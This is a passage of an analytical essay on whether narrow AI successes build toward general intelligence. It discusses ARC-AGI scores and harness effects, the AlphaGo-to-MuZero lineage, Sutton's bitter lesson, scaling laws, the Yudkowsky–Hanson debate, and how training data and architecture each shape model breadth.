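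This pattern partly supports Chollet's argument. Training ever larger models to predict text greatly increased their skill but hardly changed their scores on unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the later progress to reasoning during the test, and reports that even in March 2026 models without such reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. But reasoning models start from the same kind of text-trained network, so the earlier training was still useful.

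On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. The winner of that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition, which anyone can run offline, scored 91.25%.

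### Two ways to run ARC-AGI-3

The scores on the games depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game. ARC Prize uses two:

- **The standard harness** is the same for every company. After each move, it carries forward only what the model chose to write in its reply and discards the hidden reasoning behind it. A person playing this way would forget everything between moves except their notes.
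- **The provider adapter** uses memory features that a company built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses a long history when it no longer fits, a step called compaction.

Neither harness changes the model's weights or explains the games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
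| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The Decoder reported the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reported Fable's 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, while Faisal put it at 81.2% in December. Fable is ahead of Astra on the standard harness by either figure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even wider gap between the two harnesses than Astra, scoring 49.8% on one and 97.5% on the other.

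In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warned against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses.

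The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the provider adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human testers, who also remembered what they had been thinking. The adapter only gives a model better access to its own earlier reasoning, while some other harnesses include strategies for particular games. In one early trial, a harness made by researchers who had studied a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. That harness contained human knowledge of how to play, which is what Chollet means by buying skill.

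### Efficient learning or practice at the format?

On the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Astra wrote down compact rules for each game, such as which control rotated which part, and used them to plan several moves ahead.

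Action counts, though, measure only the experience gained during the game, while Chollet's full definition also includes priors. A model's training is part of its priors, and it includes far more text and pictures than anyone sees in a lifetime. If the training also included thousands of similar games, the generalisation difficulty would be lower than it looks. The private games and the check for similarity reduce this risk but can't rule it out, because a developer could invent its own practice games.

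Practice at the format is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because it would mainly improve scores on similar games, and GPT-6.2 Astra also came first at controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Better handling of pictures may explain some of it. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that closely imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, though it had scored only 0.4% on the private grid games. The text games were only rough equivalents, and the public grid games are easier than the private ones, but the result suggests that models could already discover unfamiliar rules when they didn't have to find them in a picture.

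Efficiency in other resources, such as money, is still poor. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

Some researchers try to reduce the training itself. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles but 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde leaves language models out of the comparison and considers the benchmark unsolved as a test of learning from little data. This approach is closer to what Chollet's formula measures, and its results are much less impressive than Astra's.

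Chollet treats the recent scores as real progress. According to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion with intenex, he had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. Astra took about half that time, and he wrote that the pace would surprise many people. ARC Prize, where he works on the tests, called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

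In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also considered the model a real advance. He had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he saw Astra's written rules as vindication. He wrote that the robustness of the ability was still unknown, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks outside the test.

Each new version of ARC-AGI has reset scores to near zero, which is weaker evidence of a lasting gap than it appears. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for tasks that current models fail will get a low starting score as long as such tasks exist. How long scores stay low is more informative. They stayed low for about five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than two on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 if the adapter counts. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early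 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas instead of combining known ones.

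## General methods and computing power

Step 4 of the narrowness argument is that general intelligence is a separate problem that success at narrow tasks does not help solve. The main reply is that a successful narrow system can yield a method that works on other tasks, even if its weights are useless for them. AlphaGo's method, though not its weights, helped a program play chess once DeepMind had removed the parts that applied only to Go.

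### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind did this in three steps:

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What stayed specific to each game |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, input grids of Go facts, quick games played to the end during the search | Rules, scoring, board symmetry, weights |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetry, search settings tuned for Go | Rules, input and output formats, weights |
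| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Input and output formats, legal moves in the current position, weights |

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned by playing only against itself, starting from random weights. A single network gave each move a probability p and estimated the result of the game, v. The search program used these to run 1,600 simulations, and how often it visited each move gave a better set of probabilities, π. Training then reduced

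(z − v)² − Σ π · ln p

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if it lost. Suppose the network gives a move 10% and the search raises that to 60%. Training pushes the network towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can improve on it again.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

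A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) therefore left this step out of AlphaZero, which they described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves.

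AlphaZero's chess network trained for nine hours on 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, according to Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*.

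People still had to describe each game to the program. The input used 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, to include information such as castling rights and captured pieces. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. The method was general, but each game had its own network.

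AlphaZero's search used the exact rules to work out what the board would look like after each imagined move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with three learned functions:

s = h(what the program has seen)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

Here h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers s. Given an action a, g predicts the reward r and the next list s′, and f supplies the move probabilities and the value. The list only has to lead to correct predictions of rewards, moves and results, so it does not have to resemble a board.

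MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also reached a median score of 2,041% of human level on 57 Atari games, against 1,921% for the previous best program. But it trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, more than ten years of continuous play. A version trained on about 39 days of play per game reached 731%.

### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. His argument has four premises, all of them historical:

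1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computing power through search and learning.

A fifth premise underlies the other four: the price of computing keeps falling exponentially. Sutton concluded that researchers should build only general methods for discovering structure into their systems, and leave out what people have already discovered.

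Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, speech programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract performed worse than statistical programs that did far more calculation. If search and learning worked best in all four fields, the White House's advisers were wrong to treat narrow AI as separate problems that each needed different methods.

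All four are narrow tasks, though, with an agreed measure of success. Katherine Bailey raised this objection to Sutton in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019). In a passage quoted in *A Turing Award for deep learning*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, she accepted the lesson for vision and speech, where the measure matches the real goal, but suggested it might not apply to a goal as vague as "solving intelligence". This was a good objection in 2019, because nobody had shown that improving one measurable score could also produce many different abilities.

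### How much human design remains

Within a week, Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning methods had only moved the human work elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, chose the training procedure and labelled the data. He gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, and in Brooks's view, collecting enough labelled pictures to teach a network this would be another way of building in human knowledge.

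The AlphaGo Zero experiments support him on the importance of design. Replacing AlphaGo's older network with a residual network, in which layers adjust their input instead of replacing it, added over 600 Elo rating points, enough for the stronger program to win about 97% of games. But the residual design came from image recognition. Human work on a general method like this can help with many tasks, unlike a hand-written rule about king safety, which is useful only in chess.

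Sutton accepts that design matters. His essay lists convolution among the ideas that modern vision networks keep, and in the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they improve with more computing power. Brooks's claim that most problems need their own network architecture holds up less well now that one basic design, the transformer, handles text, pictures and robot commands. Language models also learn mostly from unlabelled text, though people wrote it.

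Brooks also objected to the cost. Computing power per chip was growing more slowly, and he thought training that only very large companies could afford was not a sustainable way to make progress. He was right that only those companies could afford it, but training kept growing despite the slowdown because they bought many more chips.

### What ten times the computing power buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power, data and weights. In its simplest form, the scaling law for computing power is

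L(C) = aC^(−b)

where L is the average error per token, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), used the values for GPT-3, which are a = 2.57 and b = 0.048. C is in petaflop/s-days, and one of these is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second. GPT-3's training took 3,640 of them, so

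L = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

With ten times as much,

L = 2.57 × 36,400^(−0.048) ≈ 1.55

The error falls by about 10%. Since the error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, the typical value of p rises from about 18% to 21%. Halving the error would take nearly two million times the computation.

The simple law cannot hold forever, because it implies that the error approaches zero, and no model can predict exactly what a writer will say next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a constant for the error that no amount of computing removes. It also treats the law as a pattern that holds over the range researchers have measured but may not hold beyond it.

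### The scaling hypothesis

A 10% drop in error sounds like a poor return, but Branwen thought such drops could bring general intelligence. He distinguished two views:

- **The strong scaling hypothesis** is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data.
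- **The weak scaling hypothesis**, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one at a time, although each part will improve with scale.

He argues for the strong version by looking at what a model still has to learn at each stage. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and grammar brings it to around 2. People need about 0.7. The remaining errors include sentences such as "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Always getting the pronoun right would improve the average by less than 0.02 bits per character, but it requires the model to connect a name with a pronoun several words later. To make the last small gains, a model therefore has to keep track of people, causes and arguments.

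Branwen admitted that this reasoning had never convinced him before GPT-3. He had thought that learning to reason from text might require more text than exists, or that models might spend all their capacity on memorising facts. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt changed his mind. GPT-3's error was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, which makes the change in ability more striking than Branwen's own estimate suggested. He had put the drop at about half because he compared a figure in bits with one based on natural logarithms.

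Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that "the curves have not bent". But developers relied on more than size, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply only once models reasoned at length. In 2020 Branwen had imagined a much larger network that would train on text, video and robotics, and would also learn and plan like MuZero across thousands of tasks. According to an editor's note from 2025, this is roughly what happened. This approach is a less pure form of scaling than the strong hypothesis, but it is much closer to that hypothesis than to building a mind part by part.

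### Lower error and broader ability

A scaling law predicts error, and a model could get better at predicting text without getting better at reasoning. The LessWrong essay *Larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that larger models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That forecast was wrong, as models have since proved open conjectures.

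However, a model's error does not reliably predict its ability at a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined earlier results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, and on others it gets worse before it improves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance reliably as an unsolved challenge. GPT-3's sudden success at two-digit addition was an early example of this difficulty.

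The training data explain part of the irregularity. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), error predicts ability well as long as the data stay the same, even if the model's size or architecture changes. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that the choice of data has the most influence on how training error carries over to error on other tasks. So a lower error means greater ability at the kinds of thing the data contain.

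### Tasks with cheap practice

Sutton's lesson also came from tasks where practice or data were easy to get. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that planning methods that need exact rules could not be applied directly to robots or digital assistants.

MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still practised inside game software that could supply billions of frames. Its learned model also seems to have been less accurate for Atari than for Go, since longer searches greatly improved its play at Go but stopped helping on Atari beyond about 100 simulations per move. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested extending that program's method to "structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

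Language has no exact simulator, but a vast supply of existing text made it easier to learn. Sutton thinks that relying on this text will also limit language models. He told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made enormous use of computing power but depend on human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence because they do not keep learning from their own experience.

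Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, asked whether developers could get past the limit by generating artificial data. Sutton called that "a big mistake", since any simulated world is far simpler than the real one. His colleague Javed added that human experts would have to decide which data were good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, the experts would first have to work out how, whereas a drone that learned from experience could work it out itself. When Huang pointed out that some self-driving cars train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to correct the simulator whenever it fails to match real roads.

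This objection is stronger for drones than for mathematics or programming. AlphaZero's games were also artificial data, and they worked because the rules were exact. Proof checkers and software tests can assess a model's attempts in a similar way. Sutton accepts that the rules are known in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can verify each step of a proof. But he said AI had no examples of a system that learns how its world works and then plans with that knowledge. MuZero is one. Javed made the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, such as "fly to another city". This is more defensible, because MuZero's model predicted only one action at a time.

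Alfred Lin, the other interviewer, said that people also depend on inherited knowledge, since school gives them the results of 10,000 years of work. Sutton agreed that prior knowledge and learning should support each other, and Javed had no objection to training on human text first. Both complain that the model then stops learning. On this view, a language model could be a useful starting point for an agent that learns from experience, as Gemini was for SIMA 2.

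### Before and after 2020

By the end of 2019, DeepMind had one method that worked on three board games and 57 Atari games. This was strong evidence against the idea that every narrow problem needs its own solution, but weak evidence that general competence was near, because each game still required a new network and a huge amount of practice. Sceptics were right that the trained systems were narrow, but any who concluded that the successes did not build on one another were wrong.

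The missing evidence came in 2020 from GPT-3, which performed many tasks with one set of weights. More computing power made this possible but cannot by itself explain it. By the estimates Branwen cites, training GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero (3,640 petaflop/s-days against 1,860). But GPT-3 trained on text about almost everything people write about, rather than on a single game.

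## Does generality come from architecture or from accumulated content?

GPT-3 differed from AlphaGo Zero in both architecture and training data, so either difference could explain why GPT-3 was so much broader. There are two competing hypotheses about which matters more, and both predate these systems.

- **The architecture hypothesis** is that a few insights into how to build a mind are enough for general ability. A machine with the right design can then pick up whatever knowledge it needs.
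- **The content hypothesis** is that general ability is mostly a large store of knowledge and skills, which people or machines have to gather piece by piece.

A narrow system might be one or two ideas away from a general one if generality comes from architecture. If it comes from accumulated content, breadth grows slowly, and every narrow success adds a little to it.

### The 2008 debate and Cyc

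Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the architecture hypothesis and Robin Hanson the content hypothesis, first in blog posts in 2008 and then in a live debate in 2011. They were arguing about "foom", the idea that a single AI could improve itself enough to outstrip the rest of the world within weeks. Foom is plausible only if a few very powerful insights are still missing. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten were missing, possibly just one or two, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores both men's predictions.

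Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from the human brain. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he imagined two observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome, so they ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. They aren't, and Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in brain design can bring an enormous range of abilities. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson attributed the same gap to culture. He argued that language and free hands let people pass on what they had learned, while chimpanzees had too little culture for their knowledge to build up. He added that most of the value in any technology comes from many small improvements, and that AI had mostly advanced when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power.

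Hanson's model for the content hypothesis was Cyc, a database of common sense that Douglas Lenat's team began building in 1984. They entered everyday facts by hand, in a form that a computer can reason with. For example, "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link called "works-as" between the entries for Bob and engineer, and a program combines such links into proofs. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat described computers as "fine idiot savants" that lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge people fall back on. Etzioni later identified nearly the same problem, but Lenat thought Cyc would solve it.

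The work was hard because everyday facts have exceptions. Lenat (1995) noted that some of his own examples were wrong during heart surgery, so the team had to record the contexts in which each fact held. He had high hopes that Cyc would make progress in understanding language and learning for itself over the next ten years. By 2011, Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Cyc now contains about 25 million statements, by its company's count, but today's leading models don't use it.

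Yudkowsky had predicted this failure and explained it with a test: replace every English name in an AI with a meaningless symbol and see what the AI can still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing about the real world. The test is less damning than it looks, because a language model's tokens are also arbitrary numbers. If OpenAI had numbered GPT-3's tokens in a different order before training, the model would have learned just as much. Relations between meaningless symbols can evidently support a great deal of knowledge if there are enough relations and the system learns them itself.

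### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived the dispute. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the system had been trained without centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He wrote that, on Hanson's view, such knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. He added that one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simplified design, without buying specialised parts from other companies.

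Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, while the real world may contain facts that take a long time to gather however fast a machine thinks. He asked anyone who relied on this objection to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

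Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs in many fields, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more of these tools and didn't see how it could be much evidence either way. Most software solves problems with complicated combinations of such tools. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of broadly capable systems, once they existed. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

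Hanson was right about the evidence, though his estimate now looks far too long. AlphaGo Zero did not need human knowledge because Go allows unlimited practice by self-play, but nobody can generate medical knowledge that way.

### Why each side can claim language models

GPT-3 was the kind of broad system that Hanson wanted to wait for. It repeated one basic design layer after layer, with no separate module for French or arithmetic, and its code was simple by the standards of large software. But its 175 billion weights stored what it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a defender of Hanson could say that the complexity was in the weights rather than the code.

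Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 as evidence for his side. In a later discussion quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he said that it had a simpler architecture and generalised more than even he had argued for, whereas Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". The essay's author searched the debate for a clear prediction of this kind and could not find one. The essay sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, and with Hanson on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI projects can share improvements. It leaves the dispute over content undecided, though it notes in Hanson's favour that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 language model listed 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture.

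Yudkowsky has also said he was unpleasantly surprised by how fast simple systems improve with more computing power. He now thinks AI could gain a lot of ability before any self-improvement begins, and might stay well short of superintelligence for a while, rather than making the sudden jump he defended in 2008.

Four systems show why neither hypothesis is enough alone:

| | Content from one field | Content from many fields |
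|---|---|---|
| **Mostly hand-written design** | Deep Blue: champion at chess, nothing else | Cyc: facts about everything, few abilities |
| **General learning design** | AlphaGo Zero: superhuman at Go, nothing else | GPT-3: many tasks from one set of weights |

Only the system with both became broad. But the four also differ in computing power and much else, so controlled experiments are better evidence.

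### Same architecture, different data

Program code is a useful test case because many researchers believe that training on it improves reasoning in general. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, found that language models reasoned best when code made up about 25% of their training data. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this belief by training models from scratch on a collection of 10 trillion tokens. They then removed either the code or the mathematics and scaled up the rest to keep the total the same.

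Models trained with code were better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics. The loss was mostly on difficult problems. Mathematics data raised scores in competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.30%.

The loss in mathematical ability may come largely from having less mathematics to learn from, so the result does not mean that reading code damages that ability. If code makes up 20% of the data, removing it leaves room for 25% more of everything else (1 ÷ 0.8), including mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also counted only standalone programs as code, so both versions of the data included documents that mix code with explanation. They think those mixed documents produced much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code.

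*The Magic Correlations* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in models with 1 billion weights, trained on data that was 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of physical common sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Correlations measure how consistent a pattern is, not how large the effect is, and the paper warns that patterns in small models may not hold in larger ones.

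*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is more favourable to code. It compares four versions of each of 14 models: one with no further training, and three fine-tuned on code, ordinary language or an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions trained on code came first on 64% of language tasks and 86% of tasks in mathematics and understanding code. The 64% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four versions included code and one of them would come first half the time by chance, or two-thirds of the time if the version with no further training never won. The 86% is less likely to be due to chance.

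With the architecture fixed, a model's strengths depend heavily on its training data, as the content hypothesis predicts. But removing mathematics from that data also affects performance in programming contests, which wouldn't happen if general ability were just a collection of separate skills. Adding training data for a task doesn't always have a visible effect on that task either. In an experiment that varied 30% of the training data, *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) found that only 14 of 27 tasks responded detectably to the amount of training on the same task. Some of the other 13 may have improved too little to measure.

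### Same data, different architecture

Silver and colleagues ran the opposite experiment for AlphaGo Zero, training several network designs on the same set of games. Using a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The combined gain of about 1,200 points implies odds of about 1,000 to 1 in a game against the old design (10^(1200/400)). The better architecture made the program much stronger at Go but did not enable it to do any other task.

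For language, the important comparison is between transformers and recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer keeps a record of every token in its window and uses a step called attention to look back at them directly. The weight it gives to an earlier token j is

exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

where q is a list of numbers calculated from the current token and kⱼ is a list calculated from token j. The better the two lists match, the more information the network takes from that token.

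In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on the same text. The recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers kept improving across the full 1,024-token window. GPT-3 learned tasks from examples in its prompt, and a long prompt is of little use to a network that gains nothing from text more than 100 tokens back. In this case, a single insight about architecture seems to have mattered a great deal for the range of tasks a model could learn.

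Newer recurrent designs, including state-space models, use their memory much better, but its fixed size still limits how much they can recall. A network whose memory holds 1 million bits cannot reproduce a random list of names and numbers that takes 2 million bits to write down, however well it is trained. Some recent models therefore combine state-space layers with a few layers of attention.

Other design choices made surprisingly little difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide transformer with only 6 layers came within 3% of the prediction error of a narrower one with 48. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas matter most better than Hanson's view that progress requires endless detail. But the ideas work only with a lot of data and computing power, and later progress fits Yudkowsky's view less well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman attributed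 GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred small improvements instead of a few big ones.

### Learning with almost no human content

If architecture were enough, a well-designed system should become broad without learning from people. AlphaGo Zero and its successors learned without examples of human play, but each trained network played only one game. Vakde's small network learned only from ARC puzzles, which people wrote, and it does nothing but solve ARC puzzles.

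More complicated games give mixed evidence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that DeepMind's StarCraft II program and OpenAI's Dota 2 program both had to start training from human play. This is right about StarCraft, where DeepMind began with recordings of human games, but wrong about Dota. OpenAI's program started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, though people designed the rewards that guided it. A program can therefore learn even a game with hidden information and thousands of decisions without human examples, as long as it can practise enough.

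GPT-3, Gato and RT-2, by contrast, learned from things people had written or photographed. Language models also provide an answer to part of Yudkowsky's 2017 challenge. People took centuries to gather the world's knowledge, but a model can absorb much of the written part in months. This supports Hanson's view that the knowledge is necessary and Yudkowsky's view that a machine can take it in quickly.

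### Does breadth now come from one training environment at a time?

AI companies now supplement text from the web with purchased reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice versions of real work where a program can check the result. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this is evidence against general AI arriving soon. One environment teaches a model to use a web browser and another to build financial models in Excel, but people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need. He wrote that building in these skills is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

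The researcher Beren Millidge compared the way companies now pay experts to write questions and worked answers to the way they built expert systems in earlier decades, by paying experts to turn their reasoning into rules. Cyc was a similar effort. On this account, current models are broad largely because their training data covers many subjects.

Patel described a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that nobody will build one training programme for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the next small task. A person can do a hundred such tasks a day, and the tasks change from day to day.

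The example is persuasive, but pointless and hopeless are not the only options. A company that expected models to learn on the job within three years would still have good reason to sell a model that can use Excel now. Patel considered a related reply, that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and terminals, but thought people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

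How much the environments matter depends on what happens outside them. Suppose that training covers a share c of the tasks people want done, that the model succeeds at 90% of those, and that it succeeds at a share g of the rest. Overall it succeeds at

0.9c + (1 − c)g

With c at 0.3, the result is 34% if g is 0.1 and 69% if g is 0.6. Patel's argument relies on g being low and rising slowly. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested the opposite, that enough varied environments might produce general competence at acting, much as varied text produced general common sense. The commenter also thought that a company's many AI agents could identify which skills they lacked and build the environments to learn them. The agents might need 1,000 times as much practice as a person but get it faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. This wouldn't work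 for tasks such as winning a war, which nobody can practise 1,000 times.

There is little published evidence on whether reinforcement learning in one field helps in others, and most of it concerns closely related skills. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on five types of reasoning task based on code. Over 190 training steps, scores rose on all four tests the researchers tracked. They report a 9.8% gain that they interpret as transfer to general problem-solving, and an 8.9% gain on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. But writing programs is closely related to reasoning about them, so the MBPP gain is little evidence of transfer to distant fields. Training on walking routes in *Grand Theft Auto* had similarly local effects.

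Events since December 2025 count against a very low g. Patel's clearest case was robotics, because developers had to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. Within a year, GPT-6.2 Astra was controlling a simulated humanoid with only a few practice attempts per task, and finishing unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. These are much bigger jumps than going from one kind of coding problem to another. But AI companies rarely publish a full list of their training environments, so outsiders often can't tell whether a skill transferred from elsewhere or the company trained the model on something very similar.

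## Where specialist systems still beat general models

Even if one model can learn hundreds of tasks, a system built for just one of them may do that one better. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave a general reason to expect this in March 2016, in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*. He was comparing machines with people, but his reasoning applies equally to general AI models. It has three premises:

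1. Someone can state the goal of the task precisely.
2. The competing machines are otherwise equal.
3. Any capacity that the task does not need is overhead, so a machine without it does better.

Littman used tools as examples. A hand axe digs up roots better than a bare hand but, unlike the hand, cannot hold a spear. A hoe digs better still but cuts wood less well than the axe. He added that performance on a fixed goal improves as the range of permitted designs widens. The deepest unaided swim was 331 feet, divers with fins and weights have gone more than twice as deep, and machines have carried people to the bottom of the ocean, about 6.8 miles down.

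The diving example is nearly true by definition, because the best of a larger set of designs cannot be worse than the best of a smaller one. But the larger set also contains general machines, so the best design could be one of them. Littman needs the third premise to rule this out, and that premise assumes that learning about other things doesn't help with the task. RT-2 is a counterexample, because pictures from the web roughly doubled its robot's success in unfamiliar conditions.

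The second premise also rarely holds in practice, because a general model serves many customers and its developer can therefore spend far more on data and computing power than most specialist systems receive. When the networks were the same size, Gato did worse at Atari than one trained only on Atari, as Littman would expect.

### Chess and Go

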